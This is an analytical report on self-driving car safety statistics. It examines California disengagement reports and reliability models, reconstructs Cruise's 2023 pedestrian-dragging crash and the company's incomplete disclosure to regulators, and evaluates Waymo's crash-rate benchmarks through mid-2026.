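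Waymo had predicted something like this in a 2019 blog post. It wrote that disengagements would occur as it entered new territory or introduced new skills, and called them "actually a good thing" because each one reveals a problem to solve. Waymo's figure recovered to about 17,000 miles per disengagement in 2022 and reached 19,234 in 2025, still well short of the 2020 peak.

Nuro drove about a quarter fewer miles in 2025 as it moved from delivery to robotaxis, and its distance between disengagements fell by about two-thirds. The new product could explain that decline, but Consumer Watchdog treats it as evidence that the technology isn't ready. The yearly totals are consistent with either explanation. Zoox's distance between disengagements fell by at least two-thirds in 2024, with no obvious cause.

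Some reported improvements are as suspicious as the declines. Cruise reported no disengagements with a safety driver in 2023, the reporting year that included its pedestrian-dragging crash. At its 2022 rate, it would have had about six in the 583,624 miles it drove with a safety driver, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 440. Either Cruise's cars had improved a lot in one year, or Cruise had changed which miles it drove with a safety driver or which takeovers it reported. Apple, which was then developing a car, went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, while cutting its test mileage sharply. A gain that large in one year is easier to explain by changes in how Apple counted disengagements or tested its cars than by better technology.

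### Studies of causes and of drivers' trust

Early studies of the reports differ on how often the driver, rather than the car, ends automated driving. According to the review in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021), Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers started about half of a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016, while Boggs, Arvin and Khattak put the drivers' share at 25% across companies, using reports up to November 2018. Zhang, Yang and Zhou, with data up to 2020, put it at 80%, according to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024). In 2023, drivers started 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, or 90%.

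For Waymo at least, this suggests that disengagements now measure something different. If the car started half of Waymo's disengagements in 2016, it detected a problem and handed over control about once every 10,000 miles that year, compared with about once every 175,000 miles in 2023. Handovers by the car would then have become about 17 times rarer, while the headline figure improved only about threefold. Some of that drop may be real progress, and some may be due to design, because a car meant to work without a driver can't count on handing over to someone and has to slow down or pull over instead. The drop also can't show whether the car has become worse at noticing its own mistakes.

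Most of the remaining disengagements depend on how nervous the test driver is. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) studied the first reports, from September 2014 to November 2015, and found that automatic and manual disengagements rose and fell together from month to month. Song and colleagues treat this as a sign of how far drivers trusted the cars. Ward summarises the same study as showing that drivers with less trust step in sooner. Zhang and colleagues likewise attributed many driver-initiated disengagements to discomfort with a manoeuvre or to precaution. If drivers come to trust the cars more with practice, they will take over less often even if the cars stay the same.

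Early reports also recorded how quickly test drivers took control after an alert. Studies found an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, faster than the 1.13 seconds that car drivers typically take to brake. Banerjee and colleagues, among others, expected reaction times to lengthen as test drivers grew comfortable. Slower reactions would make each remaining failure in testing more dangerous, but the disengagement count would not show it.

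As for causes, Boggs and colleagues attributed 89% of disengagements to the driving system:

| Cause | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Planning what to do | 35% |
| Hardware or software faults | 26% |
| Perceiving the surroundings | 21% |
| Controlling the car | 7% |

Ward adds that Boggs and colleagues found disengagements less likely on streets than on freeways, and infers that cities hold fewer unforeseen challenges. Ward may have misread the study. According to Song and colleagues, it looked at disengagements that had already happened and examined what made them automatic rather than manual. A study like that can't show which kind of road produces more disengagements per mile.

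Ward's study uses 6,584 disengagements, all from the 2023 reports. Ward first removed duplicate descriptions, which left only 312 because companies reuse stock phrases. Ward then used a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, to represent each description as a mixture of ten topics. A clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into eight groups, which Ward named by hand. The largest group contains 3,566 disengagements (54%) in which the car departed from expected safe behaviour. In 1,926 of these, the car wrongly predicted what would happen next and so planned a poor path.

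Those 1,926 cases are 29% of the total, but this does not establish that prediction was the main weakness of self-driving cars in 2023, because the data mainly reflects Apple and other companies with frequent disengagements rather than the most advanced cars. Apple reported 3,194 disengagements that year, nearly half of Ward's data, but drove only about 8% of the miles driven with a safety driver. Waymo drove 63% of those miles and supplied about 3% of the data.

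The stock phrases are a more serious problem for judging whether new kinds of failure are running out. A Good–Turing estimate depends on separating kinds that have appeared once from kinds that recur. When a company describes an odd encounter with a carnival float and a routine late lane change in the same words, the two count as one kind. According to Ward, Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn the reports into test scenarios and found that many descriptions had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

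### A reliability model of four fleets

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful attempt to measure a trend. It uses the exact dates of disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, and each vehicle's monthly mileage, for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and the robotaxi developer Pony.ai.

Their model is a Poisson process with a changing rate. If car i drives xᵢ(t) thousand miles on day t, its expected disengagements that day are

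λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

Here λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per thousand miles, the same for all its cars. Adjusting for mileage keeps a car from looking worse just because it drove more. Hong and colleagues assumed that each car spread its monthly mileage evenly over the days. They fitted three standard curves from software reliability and a spline, a curve that can follow almost any pattern.

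| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles at start | Rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2.71 million | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1.28 million | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Disengagement rates fell at three companies and stayed flat at Zoox. Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is uncertain, because in the first 200 days all its disengagements came from two cars that drove very little. Hong and colleagues found no sign that some cars in a fleet were more prone to failure than others, which is expected when every car runs the same software.

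Two of the curves that Hong and colleagues fitted differ on whether disengagements eventually stop. In the Gompertz curve, the expected total for a car driven at a steady pace levels off, so eventually none are left. In the Musa–Okumoto curve, the total keeps growing for ever, though more and more slowly. Hong and colleagues compared the curves using AIC, a score that improves (falls) with a closer fit and worsens (rises) with extra parameters. For Waymo the scores were almost identical, at 2,769.70 for the Gompertz curve and 2,769.78 for the Musa–Okumoto curve. Even 224 disengagements and 2.7 million miles of driving were not enough data to tell whether disengagements would eventually stop.

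Later reports allow a test of the Gompertz curves, which were the best of the three standard curves for both Waymo and Cruise. Extending them with the parameters that Hong and colleagues published gives these predictions, in miles per disengagement:

| Company | 2020 predicted | 2020 reported | 2021 predicted | 2021 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 25,000 | 29,945 | about 55,000 | about 7,900 |
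| Cruise | about 38,000 | 28,520 | about 140,000 | about 42,000 |

The curves predict disengagements reasonably well for one year and badly for the next. Waymo's cars disengaged about seven times as often in 2021 as its curve predicts, and new streets or a new vehicle may have caused new failures. But Cruise's cars, which had stayed in San Francisco, also disengaged more than three times as often as predicted. So part of Waymo's error is probably due to its curve falling too fast, as it would if there were more rare failures than the curve allows for. The predictions are also rough because the curves' parameters are uncertain.

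### Does experience lower the rate?

Dixit and colleagues found a strong correlation between miles driven and accidents. Sinha and colleagues (2021), using data up to 2019, found that automatic disengagements became less common as companies accumulated miles. Ward treats these findings as conflicting and suggests that the technology improved in between.

These findings are mostly compatible, because totals can grow with mileage even if each mile is safer than the last. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) likewise found that cumulative disengagements rise with cumulative miles, but this is almost inevitable because neither total can fall. Only the rate per mile helps show whether the driving is getting safer.

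The studies disagree about the rate, though. Sinha and colleagues found that manual disengagements stayed frequent while automatic ones declined, but Boggs and colleagues found that automatic disengagements became more likely relative to manual ones over time. Hong and colleagues found improvement at three of four companies. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a later study by Min and colleagues (2022) also found improvement at only some companies. The mix of companies may explain part of the disagreement, since the overall average changes whenever a company with frequent disengagements joins or leaves.

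A few years of data can be misleading about whether experience reduces disengagements. Zoox's disengagement rate was flat from 2018 to 2020, although its annual mileage roughly tripled. The distance between its disengagements then grew almost fivefold in 2021, and by 2023 it was more than a hundred times the 2020 figure.

None of these studies isolates the effect of experience. Hong and colleagues' curves track calendar time, during which companies also rewrote software, changed sensors and picked new routes. Hong and colleagues note that their data lack details such as driving speed, test environment and vehicle model. A falling rate is therefore good evidence that something improved or became easier, but weak evidence that driving more miles caused it.

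### Why the measure is weak

**Companies have to decide which takeovers count as disengagements.** *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that California's definition covers only some of the moments when automated driving ends. The Robot Report describes cases where a driver takes over for fear of a mistake, and a simulation later shows that the car would have driven safely. Some companies report such cases and others don't.

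In 2020, the average distance per disengagement ranged from 29,945 miles at Waymo to half a mile at Valeo, a car-parts maker, a ratio of about 60,000 to 1. Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles. These companies probably weren't counting the same thing or testing for the same purpose.

**Most disengagements would have been harmless.** According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo simulated what would have happened if its drivers had done nothing, and estimated that nine disengagements in 2016 would have ended in a collision, down from 13 the year before despite 50% more miles. Those nine were about 7% of Waymo's disengagements for 2016. The simulated collision rate fell by more than half, to one per 71,000 miles. A long series of such estimates would measure danger better than the headline figure does, but outsiders would have to trust each company's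 simulator. Actual crashes were much rarer because drivers did step in. Favarò and colleagues counted one for every 178 disengagements.

**Companies choose where they test.** Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told The Verge that a company wanting to look better could "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and test seriously elsewhere, according to Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*. The choice of roads can affect the figures even if a company isn't trying to look better. Waymo roughly halved its California mileage in 2017 as it expanded testing in Arizona, Texas and Washington. Its miles per disengagement in California rose by 9% that year, but that figure excludes driving in the other states.

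Publishing disengagement rates can also affect how people test. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and a former head of Google's project, told Claims Journal that drivers under pressure to keep the disengagement rate low may hesitate to switch the system on at difficult moments, which is when engineers would learn the most.

Successful driving drops out of California's disengagement reports because companies do not file them for miles driven under a deployment permit. In 2024, driverless passenger services in California were covering more than two million miles in three months, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. Driverless test miles for that whole reporting year came to only 552,895, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The total was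 3.27 million the year before, though Cruise alone drove 2.06 million of those.

Once a company has a paid service, its remaining test miles are likely to involve whatever it does not yet trust enough to use in that service, such as new software, new vehicles and new areas. This may be why Waymo's disengagement rate has hardly changed since 2022. If a company keeps moving the easy driving into its service and testing on the hard driving, its disengagement rate could stay flat for years while the service steadily improves. The rate could also stay flat because improvement has stalled.

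Adding driverless disengagements to takeovers by a cautious safety driver would make little sense, because they are different events. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* explains that with nobody at the wheel, a disengagement can only be a stop order from a remote centre or a failure that the software reports. Cruise reported none in its first 6,365 driverless miles in 2021. Pony.ai had one, in a minor single-car crash, and lost its driverless permit.

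The companies made several of these objections themselves, though not always consistently. In February 2019 Waymo cited the halving of its disengagement rate as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling edge cases. A year later, when its miles per disengagement had risen by only 20% and Cruise had almost caught up, Waymo said that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Vogt called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV", yet Cruise advertised its 2020 result, which included three final months without a reportable disengagement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because companies could explain each disengagement more fully.

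According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), the reports are not meant for comparing companies or for reaching "broad conclusions on technological capabilities". A department spokesman explained in 2020 that permit holders have different goals and test in different ways, places and conditions. Zoox therefore can't be ranked above Waymo just because it went three times as far between disengagements in 2025. Comparing one company's figures across years is safer, but only if its roads, vehicles and reporting rules stayed much the same, and the public figures rarely show whether they did.

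### What the replacement changes

California has abolished the reports, so the year to November 2025 is the last full one in the series. In February 2026, the California DMV set out proposed replacements that vary by stage. Companies would report system failures during testing with a safety driver and during deployment, stuck vehicles during driverless testing and deployment, and hard braking only during testing. The proposals also covered the notices that police issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

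Including deployed cars fills the largest gap in the record, and a braking threshold in metres per second doesn't depend on how a test driver feels. But companies still have to decide what counts as a system failure, and a car can make a serious mistake without braking hard, getting stuck or detecting a failure. The February list also doesn't include requests for remote help, which are probably the closest driverless equivalent of a takeover.

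## Did Cruise's figures give warning of its failure in 2023?

Cruise's published figures looked excellent in 2023. Its test cars had driven about 96,000 miles per disengagement in 2022, and the company said that its driverless cars crashed far less often than human drivers. On 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The case shows that a good average can be a poor guide to rare, severe failures.

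### Crash rates before October 2023

After about a million driverless miles, Cruise published a comparison with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Cruise claimed its cars had 65% fewer collisions, 94% fewer in which its car was the main contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes the study behind these claims. The University of Michigan followed 1,149 leased ride-hail cars for more than 5 million miles and found 36 crashes per million miles. Virginia Tech followed 89 cars for about half a million miles and found about 50 crashes per million miles. A statistical model combining the two datasets gave a rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million.

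The merged rate is higher than both of the rates it combines. That could be correct if each method missed crashes that the other caught, but Chen and Shladover suspect that the model counted some crashes twice. Cruise's claim implies about 23 collisions per million miles, which is 65% below the merged rate but only 37% below Michigan's.

The injury claim is based on very few crashes. The study of human drivers assumed that any impact at 5 mph or more carried a meaningful risk of injury, and estimated one such crash per 85,027 miles. A rate 74% lower means about three such crashes in Cruise's first million miles. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could have been from about 25% to 95%.

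Chen and Shladover also made their own comparison of Uber and driverless cars within San Francisco, excluding freeways. They took Uber's crashes and mileage from its 2020 report to the California Public Utilities Commission. For driverless cars, they combined the commission's mileage data with state and federal crash reports up to August 2023.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Crashes with injuries |
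|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24.0% |
| Self-driving cars with a safety driver, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 15.9% |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 11.8% |

The apparent warning in Cruise's figures probably comes from undercounted mileage. In the table, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's or Uber's, a gap far too large to be chance. But the federal crash reports cover every driverless car, while the commission's mileage covers only driving under its passenger permits. Cruise told the DMV that it drove 2.06 million driverless test miles in the year to November 2023, more than four times the unpaid-ride mileage that the table gives for about a year and a half. If Cruise's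 44 crashes happened over 2 million miles, the rate would be about 22 per million, almost exactly the rate implied by Cruise's own claim.

Chen and Shladover thought the driverless samples were too small for firm conclusions. They noted that Uber drivers may not report every minor crash, whereas self-driving companies had to. Cruise looked slightly better than Uber on injuries, even with the low mileage figure. It had two injury crashes, or 2.8 per million miles, compared with 3.7 per million for Uber drivers.

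None of these rates could have revealed a failure as rare as the one in October. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise later estimated that, without a software fix, its cars would have had a comparable crash that could badly hurt someone about once per 10 million to 100 million miles. On that estimate, the chance of seeing one in the first million driverless miles was between 1% and 10%. Cruise said the October crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than 5 million miles of total driving. But 5 million miles without such an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that such injuries happen less than about once per 1.7 million miles.

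### Earlier incidents and what changed after them

The incident record was more worrying than the averages. Complaints about stranded cars and erratic driving began almost as soon as Cruise's service did in summer 2022, according to Smart Cities Dive. Several problems stand out:

- **An articulated bus.** After one of its cars ran into the back of a bus in 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The software could mispredict how articulated vehicles move. Cruise had updated every affected car by 25 March and knew of no other collisions with this cause, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023).
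- **Emergency vehicles.** In August 2023, a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on. A passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, which would reduce the number of such encounters without making the cars better at handling them.
- **Mass strandings.** Groups of robotaxis stopped and blocked streets. Koopman and Widen describe one case attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.
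- **Pedestrians.** Two weeks after the October crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around people in the road. It had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, including the October one, and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The bus recall is a good example of the optimistic hypothesis, since Cruise found a specific weakness and quickly corrected it across the fleet. But better predictions about articulated vehicles would not help a car decide what to do when a person is underneath it.

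### What happened on 2 October

Cruise commissioned a legal review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an engineering review from the consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with the utilities commission, with parts of the engineering review blacked out. The reviews contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened closely.

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars moved off. A pedestrian then started to cross against the signal on the far side of the junction.

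| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car's software predicts that she will clear its lane in time, and the car keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
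| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her. |
| +1.78 | It stops. |
| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| +5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins to stop. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop. |

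Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software accurately tracked both, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because its sensors detected something in the road ahead.

Exponent's calculation suggests that the car could have avoided the woman if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. A brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided her completely, and the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that point. Yet Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", and Exponent said that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit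 her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software would either stop the car in place or pull it over, depending partly on which side of the car was hit. It inferred the side from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The pedestrian was so close and so low that the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore classified a frontal impact as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

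The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not classify its position as a place to stop. If the software had been right about either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed still. Its failure to recognise a person didn't matter at this stage because, as Exponent explains, after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user. Cruise had designed the software to be cautious about what the car might have hit, but the car could still drive off without knowing where that person was.

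NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists the collision detection subsystem as the faulty component and the cause as not reported. The recall covered 950 cars. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, though Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The software seems to have worked as its designers intended, in a situation they had not planned for, so it could have passed a test against its specification. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This suggests that nobody had tested anything very similar, but does not prove it, because both reviews excluded Cruise's safety processes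 from their scope.

### Was it bad luck or bad practice?

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". The day after the crash, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against grounding it because of the cars' overall safety record.

The sequence of events was unusual. A driver hit a pedestrian and fled, the impact threw her into the next lane, she landed where the lidar could barely detect her, and the map was wrong. If every such combination is a separate kind of failure, there are far too many to test one by one, as in the long-list system.

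Koopman argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging without predicting the sequence. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. The staff had video and sound, and one later recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Requiring the car to wait for their approval before moving after it hit a possible pedestrian would have given them a chance to stop it. Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging.

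A car that waits under such a rule may block traffic or an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly, which would have made a different kind of failure more likely.

Staying still can also be the wrong choice. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) speculates that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. The two crashes followed very different sequences of events, but they are closely related if a kind of failure is defined more broadly, as moving or failing to move when someone is trapped.

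It is harder to show that rapid expansion caused the crash. In June 2023, General Motors' chief executive repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons, and that its many incidents with emergency services had given ample warning. The claim about motives is an outsider's inference, and neither commissioned review examined it.

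Even so, expansion made a crash of this type much more likely. Cruise estimated that a fleet driving 100 million miles a year with the old software would have one to ten similar collisions annually. Vogt may have been right that the event was extremely rare per mile, but a company planning to drive that far had to prepare for it. Bad luck therefore seems to be the main explanation for the first impact, and weak safety design for the dragging.

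### How the service ended

Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order described the crash, but they too left out the worst part, the dragging. Cruise included it in the third report, a month after the crash.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. In the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, staff played or tried to play a video over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the staff meant to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

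The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the way the car had responded to the pedestrian and Cruise's failure to disclose what had happened. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

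## Have Waymo's crash rates fallen as its mileage has grown?

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, whereas Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million miles when the service ended. Waymo also publishes enough detail for outsiders to work out how its crash rate has changed. It had about a fifth fewer injury crashes per mile over its newest miles than before, but chance and easier streets could explain much of that drop. Rates seem to have fallen faster for the kinds of crash that depend more on Waymo's own driving.

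### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It starts with state records of police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which excludes freeways, and divides by the miles people drive on those roads.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The fair comparison is 3.3, because Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

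Waymo then makes two adjustments to the injury benchmark. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It also reweights the benchmark by location, using map cells of about half a square mile:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in cell c) × (human crash rate in cell c)

Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense areas, where people crash more often, so Waymo reweights its human benchmark to match where its cars drive. When this reweighting began in October 2024, it raised the benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

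Both adjustments are reasonable, and both make Waymo look better. If they still have about the same effect, removing them would lower the current benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, still three times Waymo's rate. The estimated number of injuries avoided depends more heavily on the adjustments. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury, based on 841 fewer injury crashes than expected at the benchmark rate. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510 crashes.

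The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as an alert person.

Waymo's injury crash rate includes crashes in which anyone is hurt, in any vehicle or on foot, regardless of fault. The Waymo must be in traffic, not parked, and something must touch it. This matches how police records count vehicles, but it leaves out crashes that a Waymo helps to cause without being hit. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Under this rule, the crash doesn't count towards Waymo's injury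 rate because nothing touched the Waymo.

### The record to June 2026

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
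| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo has only about 20% more. Much of Waymo's 90% advantage over human drivers in San Francisco therefore comes from their high crash rate there.

Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark, at 0.29 per million miles compared with 1.61. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% below it. Waymo does not correct either comparison for unreported crashes.

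The table covers five areas where Waymo has driven a lot. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had also opened to the public in other cities, including Houston and Dallas, but these rates exclude crashes there.

### The rate over the newest miles

Waymo's published crash rates are averages over all its rider-only miles, so they are slow to reflect recent changes. Its earlier figures, which run to September 2025 according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), averaged 0.74 injury crashes per million miles over 127.2 million miles, or 94 crashes. By June 2026, the average was 0.67 over 271.3 million miles, or about 182 crashes. The difference is 88 crashes in 144 million miles, a rate of 0.61 per million for the miles added after September 2025.

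Because Waymo rounds its averages, this calculation could be off by about 0.02 either way. Its other figures give a more exact count. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected at the benchmark rate, a reduction of 82.12%, so it had 841 × 17.88 ÷ 82.12 = 183 injury crashes. The rates for individual cities give the same total. With 183 crashes, the marginal rate is 0.62.

Atlanta distorts the comparison slightly because its whole history entered the figures at once in March 2026. Without Atlanta's seven crashes and 8.6 million miles, the marginal rate is 0.60. Applying the same method to Waymo's figures for December 2025 and March 2026 gives a rate for each quarter. The table leaves out Atlanta, and its brackets show the range of true rates consistent with each count at 95% confidence.

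| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) | 39 | 0.31 (0.22–0.42) |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 (0.43–0.93) | 9 | 0.21 (0.09–0.39) |
| January–March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 (0.44–0.94) | 17 | 0.38 (0.22–0.61) |
| April–June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 (0.34–0.78) | 13 | 0.27 (0.15–0.47) |
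| All since September 2025 | 135.5 | 82 | 0.60 (0.48–0.75) | 39 | 0.29 (0.20–0.39) |

Injury crashes per mile were 18% lower after September 2025 than before. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a 39% fall to a 10% rise. Airbag crashes fell by 6%, and their quarterly count rose from 9 to 17 and then dropped to 13. With counts this small, a fall of less than about 25% is hard to distinguish from no change.

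### How much of the fall is better driving?

A change in the mix of cities can't explain the fall, because Waymo's driving shifted toward Los Angeles, where its crash rate is highest. Los Angeles made up 20% of the miles before September 2025 and 31% since. If each city had kept its earlier rate, there would have been 106 injury crashes since September 2025 instead of 82.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles to September 2025 | Since then |
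|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 (33 crashes) | 0.53 (19) |
| San Francisco | 0.88 (34) | 0.48 (21) |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (23) | 0.84 (35) |
| Austin | 0.63 (4) | 0.48 (7) |

The rate fell in all four cities, but San Francisco accounts for 17 of the 24 missing crashes, and Waymo's driving there also changed. In a June 2026 post, Waymo (2026) describes connecting its Bay Area service and expanding to airports. The area's human benchmark was 7.91 over the miles to September 2025, and the later averages imply about 5.6 for the miles since. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, so the drop probably means they were spending more time in places where people crash less. A revision to the benchmark could also have lowered it.

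Across the four cities, the implied human benchmark is 14% lower for the newest miles than for the earlier ones. Waymo's rate fell by 18%, so it barely changed relative to human drivers, from 18.6% of their rate to 17.7%. But dividing by the benchmark probably overcorrects for easier streets. Waymo's rate differs little between San Francisco and Phoenix, which suggests that easier streets help its cars less than they help people. The real improvement is probably between almost nothing and about 20%.

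The definition of an injury crash matters more for comparisons with Waymo's early years. In October 2024, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity. That change, a revised report and a reviewed case together added six older crashes to its count. The federal reporting change of June 2025 should not affect the trend, because companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment.

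Waymo's injury crash rate could rise with no change in the driving if its cars drove empty less often, because a car on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles are driven empty.

Waymo's early record includes too few crashes to show whether its injury crash rate has since risen or fallen. The usual count for its first years without a driver is three injury crashes in about 7.1 million miles. That would be 0.42 per million, which seems better than the recent rate, but three crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024), who made the first full comparison over those miles, found injury crashes 80% below the human rate, which fits about four crashes better than three.

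The clearest sign of improvement comes from outside the company and predates September 2025. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind IIHS's release, gives yearly counts of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes in 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 47 in 40 million miles in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. It fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, while the human rate stayed near 4. Injury crashes rose from six to eight, but their rate fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles.

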